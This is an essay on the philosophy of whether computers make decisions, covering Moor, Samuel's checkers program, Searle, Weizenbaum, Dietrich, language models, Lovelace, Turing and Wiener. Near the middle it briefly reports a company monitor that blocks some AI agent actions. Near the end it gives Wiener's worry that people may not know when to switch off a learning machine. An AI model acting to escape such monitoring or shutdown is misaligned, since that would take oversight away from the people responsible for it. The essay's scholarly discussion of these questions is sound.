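# Can computers be decision makers, or only the humans who use them?

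## What it means to say that a computer decides

Philosophers of computing have argued since at least the 1970s over whether computers make decisions or are only tools that people use to make them. The dispute arises wherever an institution leaves a choice to a program, as when a bank uses one to handle its small loans. An applicant enters her income, her debts and the sum she wants to borrow. The program compares her figures with the records of earlier borrowers and computes a score. Because the score is below the bank's cut-off, the program sends her a refusal without any employee reading the application.

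Who refused the loan? The program did, one might say, since nobody else looked at her case. Or the bank did, because the refusal went out in its name and the money is the bank's. Or the manager who set the cut-off did, or the programmers who wrote the scoring rule. People who give these different answers can agree about everything that happened in the machine and in the bank. They disagree about what a decision is, and so about which of those events to call one. ("Computer" here means any computing system that is not a person, from a checkers program of the 1950s to an AI agent of 2026.)

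### Moor's question

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, asked what limits people should put on handing decisions to computers. He thought computers might someday be full decision makers on matters of human welfare, and perhaps already were to a limited extent. He focused on decision making because he thought that, of all computer activities, it gave computers the greatest potential for controlling people's lives.

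He saw that his title assumes computers can make decisions. If they never decide anything, there are no decisions to keep from them, and the only question left is how people should use a tool. So he first had to settle whether computers decide at all.

The rest of Moor's paper depends on whether computers can decide. Moor considers three rules for limiting computers and rejects each as a general rule. The first would bar computers from decisions that humans want to make themselves, but a computer that made certain medical decisions far better might save enough lives to outweigh the pleasure of choosing. The second would bar them from decisions that humans make more competently, but some work is so dull or dangerous that sparing people from it could be worth some loss of skill. The third would bar them from decisions that humans cannot override, but Moor imagines computer-driven cars that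 kill far fewer people, with accidents soaring whenever a passenger takes over. He accepts only one prohibition, that computers should never decide our basic goals and values or how to rank them. These arguments are about whether a computer or a human should decide, which makes little sense to ask unless both can.

### Two senses of making a decision

Moor distinguishes a narrow and a broad sense of "making a decision". In the narrow sense, it means only selecting a course of action, however that selection comes about. Someone whom a magician asks to pick any card makes a decision in this sense just by taking one. In the broad sense, it means finding out what the options are, evaluating them, and choosing on that basis. A checkers player who considers several moves, weighs their advantages and drawbacks, and then plays one has made a decision in the broad sense.

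This distinction let Moor state the objection to his title more exactly. Hardly anyone needs to deny that a computer can arrive at a selection. A tossed coin can do that too, and a bank could refuse loans by drawing lots. The objector claims that people can use computers, like coins, to make a selection, but that computers are not the sort of thing that can investigate and evaluate alternatives. The disputed question is therefore whether computers make decisions in the broad sense, and a "decision maker" is whoever or whatever does that.

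Moor suspects that the objection seems plausible at first because people picture the computer as a machine for arithmetic. He points out in a note that this picture is already an interpretation. On one level a computer is a physical system, and we have to read its activity as symbols before we can say even that it adds. We can also read that activity in other ways. Programmers, for instance, talk of a program "deciding" whether one string of characters matches another. Moor allows that a sceptic may dismiss this as jargon, so he turns to a checkers program, which he thinks the language of decision fits more naturally.

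### How Samuel's program chose a move

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes a checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM to study machine learning. The choice of game matters to the argument because nobody then knew a procedure that guaranteed a win or a draw at checkers. Following every possible line of play would have meant some 10^40 choices of move, which would have taken 10^21 centuries at three choices per billionth of a second. The program could not look up the right move or calculate its way to the end of the game, so it had to choose with only a partial view of the game, as people do.

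The program first looked ahead from the current board, working out every legal move and the resulting position, then every reply, and so on for several moves. In the opening it usually looked at least three moves ahead. It looked further, up to a limit of twenty moves, wherever a capture had just happened or was about to, because counting pieces in the middle of an exchange is misleading. Samuel generally limited the program to about thirty seconds a move.

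The program scored the position at the end of each line of play. It measured several features of the board, multiplied each by a weight for its importance, and added up the results. One feature was the advantage in pieces, with a king worth one and a half ordinary men. Another was mobility, the number of squares open to a player's pieces. The program could adjust the weights based on experience of play.

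The last step was to use these scores to choose a move. Samuel had the program work backward through the tree of moves, taking the reply that left it with the lowest score on the opponent's turns and the move with the highest score on its own. This procedure, called minimax, was needed because the program could not reach the highest score in the tree without the opponent's cooperation.

In an invented example, the score is 4 × piece advantage + 1 × mobility, with both features measured as the program's lead over its opponent. The program has two moves, A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each.

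| Program's move | Opponent's reply | Piece advantage | Mobility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | 1 | −2 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| A | second | 0 | 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| B | first | 2 | 0 | 8 + 0 = 8 |
| B | second | −1 | 1 | −4 + 1 = −3 |

The program plays A because the worst position that can follow is worth 2. Move B could lead to the best position, worth 8, but an opponent who plays well will answer B with the second reply, which leaves the program at −3.

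The two moves have the same average, 2.5, so a player who expected random replies would have no reason to prefer either. The program plays A because it scores each move by the opponent's best reply. Its choice also depends on the weights. If a piece were worth 1 instead of 4, the worst case would be −1 after A and 0 after B, and the program would play B. The real program did the same kind of calculation with more features and a far larger tree.

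### Why Moor called this a paradigm

Moor calls the checkers computer "a paradigm of decision making". It analyses the situation, finds the available courses of action, evaluates them and selects one based on what it has found. These are the parts of a decision in the broad sense, and one can point to each of them in Samuel's program.

People do not choose moves by adding up weighted terms, but Moor replies that a person could, only more slowly, and would still be deciding. He also doubts that it helps much to ask whether the machine decides on the same basis as a human being, because the answer depends on the description. Both look a few moves ahead, but only the machine evaluates a polynomial. In 1959 Samuel wrote that the program played much as a human player might. But in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), he reported that strong players seemed to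 jump from one aspect of a position to another without finishing any line of thought, and that the better they were, the more confused their approach looked. This weakens the resemblance considerably but does little harm to Moor's case, which requires only that the machine find options, evaluate them and choose between them, by whatever method.

A more serious doubt is that the definition uses "investigate" and "evaluate", which are words for things people do. A critic can say that the program does neither and only produces numbers that people read as evaluations. Moor's example shows that a machine can go through steps that match the definition, but it doesn't by itself show whether going through those steps is enough for deciding.

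Checkers is also a very tidy case. Samuel chose it partly because its rules are definite and its goal is clear, and he noted that many economically important problems lack definite rules. A lender, for example, has to decide what a good loan is before anyone can score one. Checkers no longer even presents a machine with a hard choice, since the University of Alberta announced in April 2007 that its researchers had solved the game, after dozens of computers had worked on it for most of the time since 1989. Samuel's program had no solution to consult, so it did much more evaluating than a program that merely looked one up would do.

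### The champion it beat

Moor adds that the program improved until it beat a human checkers champion. The claim goes back to one game in 1962 against Robert Nealey of Connecticut, and it is wrong about Nealey. IBM had billed him as a former state champion and one of the country's foremost players. Jonathan Schaeffer, the computer scientist behind the much stronger checkers program Chinook, writes in an account reprinted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* that Nealey did not win the Connecticut title until 1966 and had played in none of the premier events. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* now calls him a self-described master.

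The game was not very good either. According to Chinook's analysis, it was heading for a draw until Nealey moved his last guard off the back row. The program later blundered too and gave him a chance to draw, which he missed. In a rematch by mail, Nealey won one game and drew the other five. Schaeffer reports that in 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, who were then playing for the world championship. Samuel gives a different account, reporting that Hellman won four games by mail in 1965 and drew a fifth, played hurriedly across the board. Even so, Samuel conceded in 1967 that the program still could not outplay the masters.

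Moor wrote that one win over a champion was impressive, but that showing competence would take a substantial record against a variety of opponents. The program's record turned out to be poor. But a weak player still decides on his moves, and so does the program, if it decides at all. The Nealey story therefore weakens only claims about how well the program decided.

### How well computers decide

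Moor treats that as a separate question. By computers he means the electronic and mechanical devices that people ordinarily call computers. He excludes human beings, because counting them would make it trivially true that some computers decide as well as people. He also doesn't treat computers as persons, because he thinks there is plenty to learn about their decisions without raising the matter of civil rights. Some computers might be very good at particular kinds of decision, he says, but none would have, among other things, the variety of abilities that a person has.

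Moor thought nobody knew whether there are decisions that such machines could never make as well as we do. He held that a computer's level of ability at a given intellectual task is essentially an empirical matter, that people can gather evidence about it, and that for most such tasks it was still unknown in 1979 whether computers would ever match human beings. He thought the evidence supported neither of two camps that considered the matter more or less closed. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, pioneers of artificial intelligence, had predicted in 1958 that within the visible future machines would handle the whole range of problems open to the human mind. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had concluded in 1972 that significant further progress was extremely unlikely.

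Logical limits on computers do not settle the question either. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But this limit seems to apply to people too, and Moor expected computers to be better than people at telling whether programs will stop, if anyone seriously tried it.

Moor names two main kinds of evidence, the record of past decisions and the reasons the decision maker can give. The record matters most where the standards are clear, as in betting on horses. The reasons matter more where the standards are fuzzy, as when a professor grades essays, because nobody can count the correct decisions. Moor's example of a computer that could supply reasons is MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on drugs for bacterial infections. It worked from more than 200 rules and could show which ones had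 led to its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75 percent of its recommendations acceptable.

The bank's program falls between these cases. The bank can see which of its borrowers repay, so it builds up a record of the loans it granted, but it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. A good record is therefore weak evidence that the bank was right to refuse the applicant in the example, and she has more reason to ask why she was refused.

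Computers now choose much more than moves in a game. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published figures on its own use of its model Claude in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading here means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The rules of checkers gave Samuel's program its options at every turn, whereas a system working from such a prompt has to find many of the intermediate steps itself. Anthropic reports no area in which Claude works fully autonomously, which would include identifying the problem. It also says that it analysed more than a billion "agent decisions" that month and that its monitor blocked about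 one in 47,000. These are a company's figures about its own product, and its use of the word "decisions" doesn't settle whether computers can be decision makers. The word seems to cover any action that the monitor checks, and many of those may be decisions only in the narrow sense.

### Three ways to deny it

Someone who still wants to say that the program did not refuse the loan can argue in three ways. The first is that computers lack the ability to decide, because deciding takes consciousness, intention or judgment, and a machine that goes through the steps without them is only imitating a decision. The second is that somebody else had already decided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) observes that the designers of an automated system determine ahead of time how decisions should be made, and on this view they made the decision to refuse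 before the applicant applied. The third is that the bank merely used the program, so the decision belongs to the bank whatever abilities the program has. Moor thought this third argument confused the ability to decide with the power to decide. Answering one of these arguments may not answer the others.

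## Arguments that deciding takes consciousness, intention or judgment

Samuel's checkers program found its options, scored them and picked one. Anyone who denies that it decided has to name a further requirement that people meet and the program doesn't. Critics have usually named consciousness, intention or judgment. Someone who thinks computers do decide can reply that deciding doesn't require the quality named, or that some computers have it. If the requirement is too strict, people won't meet it either.

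### Consciousness

The simplest version of the argument from consciousness has two premises.

1. Nothing makes a decision unless it makes that decision consciously.
2. Computers do nothing consciously.
3. So computers make no decisions.

Moor disputes only the first premise. He points out that people often decide what to eat or wear without knowing why, and that companies spend a good deal on finding influences their customers don't notice. A driver in heavy traffic can make a series of complicated decisions while thinking about something else, and may never know she made them unless she thinks back on the trip. Because people's awareness of their own decisions ranges from full to none, Moor concludes that awareness is not essential to deciding.

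The diner's case does not refute the first premise, because a conscious decision can have unknown causes. He knows that he ordered the soup, but not what led him to order it. Only the driver seems to decide without being aware of deciding, and a sceptic can doubt even that. She may have been dimly aware of each gap in the traffic and forgotten it a second later, as people forget most of what they see from a car.

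Even if the driver really was unaware, the critic can retreat to a weaker requirement, that only a being which is conscious some of the time can make decisions, even if it isn't conscious of each one. The driver meets this requirement, since she is a conscious person whose mind was elsewhere, but Samuel's program still doesn't. Moor's example doesn't count against this version, because even if any single decision can be made without awareness, it doesn't follow that all of a being's decisions could be. Similarly, a banknote left in a drawer for ever is still money, but only because people spend other banknotes.

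Defenders of the weaker requirement still have to explain what the driver's consciousness contributed to her braking if it was busy with something else. Perhaps it contributed earlier, when she consciously learned the habits she now relies on. But if she had somehow picked up the same habits in her sleep, it is hard to see why her braking today would stop being a decision. A better answer is that she can still turn her attention to the road, so if a child runs out she will stop daydreaming and take over. That does separate her from a simple program, but the difference is her ability to notice trouble and interrupt a routine, and an engineer can build a monitor that does both. A critic who insists that only conscious monitoring counts is assuming what he set out to show.

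The critic may also say that nothing matters to a program, whereas the driver's life depends on her braking. This is probably true, and a good reason to care about her, but it is a weaker reason to say that she decides and the program doesn't. A bored trustee who cares nothing for the fund he manages still decides how to invest it. The weaker requirement may still be correct, but so far it rests on an intuition about which beings count, and the driver's unnoticed braking doesn't support it.

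In *Computationalism*, Eric Dietrich (1990) defends computers on most other points but accepts the second premise, granting that humans are conscious and computers are not. He guesses that being a computer would be like being an intelligent rock. Moor's reply has the advantage that it would work even if no computer, including those built since, were conscious.

### Intention

Alfred Mele, an American philosopher of action, holds that to decide to do something is to form an intention to do it. On his account, deciding is a momentary mental act by which someone who was unsettled about what to do becomes settled. The weighing that often comes before it is not part of the decision. Some intentions also form without a decision. A man who unlocks his office every morning intends to unlock it, but he has no doubt about whether to do so, and therefore has nothing to decide.

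This causes two difficulties for Moor. His driver, if she brakes from habit and without a moment's doubt, resembles the man at his office door, and may intend to brake without having decided to. (She might still decide whether to change lanes.) And a program could go through everything in Moor's broad sense of a decision, finding options, evaluating them and selecting one, without forming an intention. A critic who accepts Mele's account can then argue:

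1. To decide to do something is to form an intention to do it.
2. Computers cannot form intentions.
3. So computers cannot decide to do anything.

If an intention is only a state that ends the search for options and steers what the system does next, some computers form intentions. A navigation program that has fixed on a route and keeps to it is in such a state. People who accept the second premise use "intention" to mean something more, a mental state that has meaning for whoever is in it.

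Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn gave an argument that supports this premise in *Human Agency and Responsible Computing* (1992), an article that Weckert (2007) reprints in *Computer Ethics*. They were asking whether a computer can be a moral agent. Some hospitals used systems that adjusted a patient's drugs automatically, and such a system may give the wrong drug because it checks fewer variables than a doctor at the bedside would. Could the system be even partly to blame? Friedman and Kahn compare two deaths on a mountain. In one, the ground settles and dislodges a boulder, which crushes a hiker. In the other, someone who wants the hiker dead pushes the same boulder, knowing what it will do. The ground bears no moral responsibility and the killer does, because only the killer has intentionality. They take that to mean, at a minimum, the capacity for beliefs, desires, understanding, intentions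 and volition. (Philosophers also use the word more widely, for the way a thought or a sentence is about something.)

They base their conclusion on three claims: moral agency requires intentionality, human intentionality causes human actions, and computers, as people could conceive of them in 1992, cannot have intentionality.

The second claim answers people who equate humans with machines by attributing less to humans. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had proposed that a thermostat believes the room is too cold in the same sense that a person does. One way to defend this is to hold that a person's beliefs don't really affect what the person does either. Friedman and Kahn admit that nobody can disprove this view, but they see no evidence for it and doubt that anyone could live by it, since that would mean giving up the distinction between harming someone by accident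 and on purpose.

Friedman and Kahn rely on the philosopher John Searle to oppose another way of treating computers and humans as equals, which is to credit machines with real beliefs. Noorman (2023) explains in *Notes to Computing and Moral Responsibility* that Searle coined the term "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program can literally be a mind. "Weak AI" is the modest view that computers help to test explanations of the mind by simulating it.

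In his Chinese room argument against strong AI, Searle imagines himself in a room with baskets of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside hand in characters, and he looks them up by their shape and hands back the characters that the rules prescribe. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, yet he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle argues that a computer is in the same position, because a program sorts symbols by their form, and doing that does not produce an understanding of what they mean.

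Searle's story is about understanding a language, but it is easy to adapt to decisions. Suppose the incoming characters describe people who want loans, and the outgoing ones mean "grant" or "refuse". The man in the room isn't deciding about anybody's loan, because he doesn't know that loans are involved. Critics' standard answer is that the man is only one part of a system, and the question is whether the whole system understands. Searle replied that he could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head, and still know no Chinese. The argument drew 26 published commentaries when it appeared in 1980, and philosophers still disagree about it. Friedman and Kahn thought that Searle had defended himself well, though they allowed that something other than a brain might someday have a mind.

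Friedman and Kahn's conclusion is about moral agency, which requires more than deciding does. A four-year-old decides which biscuit to take, but few people would hold her morally responsible for it. The conclusion extends to deciding only with the added premise that nothing without intentionality can decide. Friedman and Kahn seem to accept this premise, since they count it as a distortion when a family sees a system that switches off life support as a purposeful decision maker, but they offer no separate argument for it.

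Dietrich draws the opposite conclusion from Searle's Chinese room. If the room answers as well as a native speaker and has no intentionality, then intentionality makes no difference to the answers, and Searle has only shown that it is useless. That doesn't follow, because a difference can matter without showing in the answers, just as a perfect forgery of a Vermeer looks as good as the original but isn't a Vermeer. Dietrich's argument does show that nobody could find out whether a machine has intentionality by checking how well it grants and refuses loans.

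Dietrich also denies that computers handle symbols purely by their form. To evaluate the expression (+ x 1) in the programming language Lisp, a computer has to look up what x currently stands for. The result is 7 if x stands for 6, and 10 if x stands for 9. What the computer does with x therefore depends on x having a meaning for the computer, regardless of what it means to the user. This supports Dietrich's argument, but only a little, because x stands only for another symbol in the machine. The bank's program can look up "income" and find 31,000 even if nothing in the program connects that number with a woman's wages.

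Dietrich suspects that "intentionality" in this debate is a jumble of other ideas, chiefly consciousness and a sense of self. If he is right, a critic who says that deciding requires intentionality is mostly repeating the argument from consciousness.

### Choosing without acting voluntarily

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Snapper argued in 1985 that computers are capable of deliberate choice, even though a programmer controls the program. In his view, however, computers lack the appropriate attitude to their choices, such as regret, so their decisions are not voluntary and they are not morally responsible for them.

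Snapper drew on Aristotle for this, though awkwardly, because Aristotle counted everything that we choose deliberately as voluntary. But the position is useful even without Aristotle, because it lets one accept Friedman and Kahn's conclusion that the drug system is not a moral agent and still say that the system chose the drug. In a later chapter on medical decisions, Snapper goes further and treats the computer as an agent that people can deem responsible for certain kinds of error. He seems to have been thinking about legal arrangements early on. A note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that in 1985 he proposed something like malpractice insurance, which would let a court hold a computer liable in civil but not criminal law.

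William Bechtel conceded less in the same year. He adapted Daniel Dennett's idea that a thing is an intentional system if we can usefully explain its behaviour by saying it has beliefs and desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he used this idea to argue that computers can have intentionality and so could be responsible for their decisions. Samuel's program easily passes this test, but the test may be too permissive, because McCarthy's thermostat may pass it too.

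In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that systems that learn by trial and error which actions bring a reward meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. They act on their surroundings and adapt their behaviour according to how well it goes. A thermostat doesn't meet these conditions. Some learning systems also use a model of their environment to predict what each action would lead to before taking one. Butlin thinks it reasonable to say that such a system acts for reasons, since it takes an action because of the result it predicts.

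Samuel's program did a simple version of both, since it adjusted its weights through play and looked ahead before it moved. If Butlin is right, the program did more than produce a selection, because it made its move for a reason, namely that every alternative led to something worse. A follower of Searle will object that nothing in the program understands this as a reason. Butlin's standard doesn't require that, and a dog that goes round a fence to reach a bone probably doesn't understand its reason as a reason either.

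### Language models

Samuel and the builders of the bank's program knew what each number in their formulas measured. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn the numbers they calculate with from enormous quantities of text. Developers may write guidelines for what a model should say, but nobody sets those numbers by hand. Researchers have recently applied the old questions about computer decision-making to these models.

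Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models neither choose nor deliberate. His conclusion, like Friedman and Kahn's, concerns moral responsibility, which he limits to agents that can commit themselves to what they do. Such an agent must be able to regard its actions as its own, and its thoughts must be about things independently of anyone else's interpretation. Keshet calls the second requirement intrinsic intentionality and holds that language models lack it, as a thermometer does. A reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people use it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, whereas a person who thinks she sees a dog in an empty yard has made a mistake.

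The title of his paper refers to how these models produce text. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, and a separate step then picks one. Suppose a bank asks a model for a one-word verdict on a loan applicant, and the model gives "grant" a probability of 0.6 and "refuse" 0.4. If the software always picks the most likely word, the applicant gets the loan. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, the chance of refusal is 40%. The bank can also change a setting called temperature, which widens or narrows the gap between the probabilities. Halving it squares both numbers and rescales them to add up to 1, so "refuse" falls to 0.16 ÷ (0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.31.

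Keshet is surely right that the draw is not a choice. An applicant who loses it is refused for no reason to do with her. But someone who thinks computers can decide would place the decision before the draw, when the model calculates the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 from her file. If anything in the process evaluates her application, that step does. When the software always takes the most likely word, chance plays no part, and whether the model decided is still an open question.

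Keshet also denies that models decide when they "reason" by writing out intermediate steps, or by producing several solutions and keeping the most frequent one. He says that they select by likelihood, consistency or some scoring rule that people supply, and that they don't understand the alternatives as competing reasons or endorse one as their own conclusion. That description may well be true, but Samuel's program also selected by score, and Moor counted that as deciding. So Keshet and Moor could agree about everything a reasoning model does and still disagree about whether it decides.

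Keshet bases part of his case on how models learn. He describes training in which a model predicts the next token of human text and never works from its own output. Training does start that way, but developers now commonly add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and the training process adjusts it according to how well they score. This doesn't give a model intrinsic intentionality, but it brings language models closer to the systems Butlin had in mind.

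Much of the current interest is in language agents, which combine a language model with a memory and the means to act. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes those that Park and colleagues built for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent records what it observes in plain English. It periodically queries the language model for general conclusions about, for example, its values and relationships, and it makes plans. *AI Wellbeing* says that this is how the agents choose what to do, and that their design is familiar from the everyday psychology of belief and desire. They are better candidates for having intentions than a bare language model, because a plan that stays in memory can govern what the agent does hours later. Keshet points out that someone who intends to keep a promise can afterwards tell whether she kept it. An agent that compares its day with its plan does something similar, though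 Keshet could still reply that the plan means nothing to the agent.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more sceptical and finds no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality or the kinds of agency that people attribute to them. It considers the philosopher Grindrod's argument that models' words really are about things. On Ruth Millikan's theory of language, words are about something when they do their job by means of a mapping between the words and the world. Grindrod argues that models use such a mapping when they produce words. The paper replies that, even if Grindrod is right, this leaves open whether the model does any of it intentionally. A model's "refuse" could be about a loan without the model intending to refuse one. On Mele's account of deciding, the model would have to intend the refusal to have decided on it. The lack of strong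 evidence for such intentions is a reason to hold back from saying that models decide, but it doesn't show that no computer could have them.

### Judgment

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the psychotherapist program DOCTOR in the 1960s, separated deciding from choosing in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). According to Just Tech's summary of the book, he saw deciding as a computational activity that people can ultimately program, and choosing as the product of judgment. Judgment can include non-mathematical factors, such as emotions, and lets people compare apples and oranges without first turning both into numbers.

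One can reconstruct an argument from this.

1. Some questions call for weighing things that have no common measure.
2. A computer can weigh things only by giving them a common measure.
3. So a computer cannot weigh what those questions call for, though it can compute an answer to them.

The second premise fits the older programs well. Samuel's program needed a fixed value for a piece in squares of mobility, and a bank's scoring rule needs a similar rate for income and debts. A language model is a less clear case, because it can compare mercy with deterrence in prose without stating an exchange rate, although its underlying computation is still arithmetic. The same may be true of people. Moor remarks, against Hubert Dreyfus, that what looks lawless or even capricious at one level may be perfectly lawlike at another. A judge who weighs mercy against deterrence doesn't feel that she is calculating,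 but her brain may be doing something that a mathematician could describe as calculation. So if judgment doesn't feel like calculation, that is poor evidence that no computer could exercise judgment.

In a passage that Moor quotes, Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that some of these may even be correct. But he says people should not give computers such tasks, because they will always reach their results "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

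Weizenbaum argues that a computer is an outsider to human affairs, as a foreigner can be to another culture. Moor replies that Weizenbaum confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A physician from outside a tribe may make better medical decisions than anyone in it, and a computer that never has a bacterial infection may be very good at deciding how to treat one. Moor also asks what Weizenbaum means by the "bases" of a computer's decisions. If he means the machine's inner workings, he hasn't shown that people should always reject them. If he means the justifications it can offer, a computer might one day support its rulings with detailed precedents or a superb theory of justice. Moor grants that this may never happen, but he doesn't accept that it's impossible.

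This reply works as a point about competence, at least in principle. But Moor's examples are medical, and bacteria behave in much the same way whoever is studying them, whereas sentencing a thief depends on what a particular society thinks theft deserves. The visiting physician also knows what it is to be ill and afraid, even if she knows nothing else about her patients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions H. S. Thompson's argument that a computer should not judge us unless it could recognise that it shares in our humanity, since otherwise it would lack compassion. Someone who agrees with Thompson can still accept everything Moor says about informed outsiders. Thompson's argument concerns who ought to judge people, however, and does not count against a computer's ability to decide.

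### If people only compute

Computationalism, a popular theory of the mind, is the hypothesis that thinking consists in computing functions. Dietrich argues that if it is true, humans and computers both have intentionality, but neither makes decisions. He says this is almost the opposite of what most people suppose, which is that both make decisions but only humans have intentionality.

Dietrich uses "deciding" in what he takes to be the everyday sense, in which a person has a few options, scores them, and then wills one of them. His example is his own choice between working on his paper and watching football. He finds that his duties outweigh his wish for fun. On the everyday view, he must still exercise his will, or he will go on sitting in front of his monitor without typing.

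A computational explanation has no use for that last step. It treats the choice as a branching function, which tests a condition and starts one of two procedures:

B(condition) = f₁ if the condition is true, and f₂ if it is false.

Here f₁ is working on the paper, f₂ is watching football, and the condition is that duty outweighs fun. If the condition is true, f₁ starts automatically, as it would in a computer. Apart from random events, the procedure and the initial state of the system determine what happens. The will has no role, so Dietrich concludes that humans compute rather than choose.

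But some decisions are hard, and in making them people seem to feel themselves exercising their will. Dietrich suggests that in such cases two goals interfere with each other. Whenever duty comes out ahead, the football goal lowers the importance of duty and restarts the comparison, and whenever fun comes out ahead, the work goal raises the importance of duty again. If duty starts at 6 and fun at 5, and each change is worth 2, duty keeps switching between 6 and 4. Neither branch of the procedure as Dietrich writes it ends the loop, so he adds an emergency routine that steps in after, say, a million rounds and in the worst case flips a coin. He thinks this could feel from the inside like agonising over a decision and then exercising one's will.

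Dietrich admits that his argument is a sketch, and he doesn't claim to have shown that computationalism is true. He claims only that if deciding takes a separate act of will, and if human thinking is computation, then people don't decide. Someone who is sure that people do decide can reject either assumption. Rejecting computationalism leaves the will as a possible difference between people and machines, although Dietrich observes that nobody knows what the will is. Rejecting the separate act of will seems the smaller loss. Moor's broad definition of a decision includes no such act, and under that definition Dietrich's branching function describes how both people and computers decide. Some philosophers told Dietrich that he had only produced another argument for determinism. He answered that the aim is to explain thinking scientifically, not to save a cherished idea of human agency. That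 is fair, but a scientific explanation of deciding needn't imply that nobody decides.

Keshet can accept most of this, because he thinks free will depends on acting for reasons and owning one's actions, and doesn't require those actions to be undetermined. But then he can't disqualify language models for only computing unless he also shows that people do something else, so his case has to rest on intrinsic intentionality.

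### Standards that people would fail

Several of these requirements would also exclude ordinary human decisions. Before the bank bought its program, a clerk might have filled in the same scorecard by hand, added up the points and refused anyone below the cut-off. She would have exercised no judgment in Weizenbaum's sense. If she thought the cut-off was foolish, she wouldn't have endorsed the result as her own conclusion, as Keshet would require. One could say that whoever designed the scorecard made the decision and she decided nothing. But that argument depends on who had already settled the matter, and it would apply to her however conscious she was.

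For similar reasons, regret is a poor test. An official who feels no regret about evicting families has still decided to evict them, and most people would blame him more for not feeling it. Snapper would have to say that the official could feel regret even though he doesn't, and the requirement would then be about what kind of being he is.

Some proposed requirements are ones that every normal adult meets, such as being conscious at least some of the time or having thoughts that mean something to the thinker. These are hard to refute, but it is just as hard to say what they add to any particular decision. A bank is not conscious, and nothing means anything to it apart from the people who work there. So anyone who accepts such a requirement, and says that the bank, not the program, refused the applicant a loan, must mean that some person at the bank refused her, although nobody there had read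 her application.

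## The argument that the programmer has already decided

The clerk with the scorecard seems to have little left to decide, because the card's designer has already decided for her. Many people think of every computer as a very fast clerk of this kind. Their argument has four steps.

1. A computer does only what its program makes it do with the data it receives.
2. So whoever wrote the program settled what the computer would do.
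3. Whoever settles what will be done makes the decision.
4. So the programmer made the decision, and the computer only carried it out.

If this argument is right, even a conscious machine with intentions would decide nothing when running a program that someone else had written.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

The idea goes back to Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculating machine that Charles Babbage designed but never built. She warned readers against exaggerating what it could do, writing that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform.

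Lovelace was writing about originality, and deciding doesn't always require originality. A diner who orders soup has made a decision, even though the soup was on the menu and many other diners ordered it too. Lovelace's remark is an argument about decisions only if we add the premise that a selection the machine didn't originate must have been someone else's decision.

According to *Intention Is All You Need* (2024), Babbage told audiences that God was a programmer and that a miracle was a change in the program. A calculating machine could count regularly for a long time and then make a jump that astonished everyone watching except the man who had set it to jump. The onlookers' surprise was not evidence that the machine had done anything on its own.

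In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing answered Lovelace partly by saying that machines often surprised him, even though he gave them their instructions. He admitted that this was often because he had worked out too hastily what they would do, so a critic can attribute his surprise to carelessness. But he also pointed out that the idea that machines cannot surprise us rests on the mistaken assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. Someone who writes a program knows its instructions but may not know what they will make the machine do.

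The word "settled" in step 2 is ambiguous. A programmer settles what the computer will do in the sense that her instructions and the data together determine it. But step 3 is true only if she has settled it in her own mind. Someone who writes down 7,919 × 6,841 has fixed the product but hasn't worked it out. If deciding means becoming settled about what to do, as Alfred Mele holds, a programmer who has never thought about a particular case has not decided it.

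Turing also asked how anyone could be certain that his own original work had not grown out of what he was taught. If shaping a decision maker were enough to count as making its decisions, our parents and teachers would have made most of our decisions.

### Wiener and Samuel

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) considered the same question for learning machines. He rejected the popular belief that "nothing can come out of the machine which has not been put into it". He thought people took dangerous comfort in this belief, because they inferred from it that humans could always intervene in the operation of a machine they had made.

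Wiener's main evidence was checkers. The simplest game-playing machine gives fixed weights to factors such as pieces and mobility, and an opponent soon finds its play rigid. A machine that learns reviews its past games and looks for the weighting that best fits the ones it won. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, checkers machines could clearly outplay their programmers. He conceded that the programmers still supplied the list of factors, but said the machines showed originality in their tactics and even in the detailed weighting of their strategy.

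Wiener accepted that people may in principle be able to understand everything a machine does, but he worried that they would understand it too late. He wrote that automatic programming deprives the designer of an effective understanding of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions. A person may therefore be able to switch the machine off but not know when to do so.

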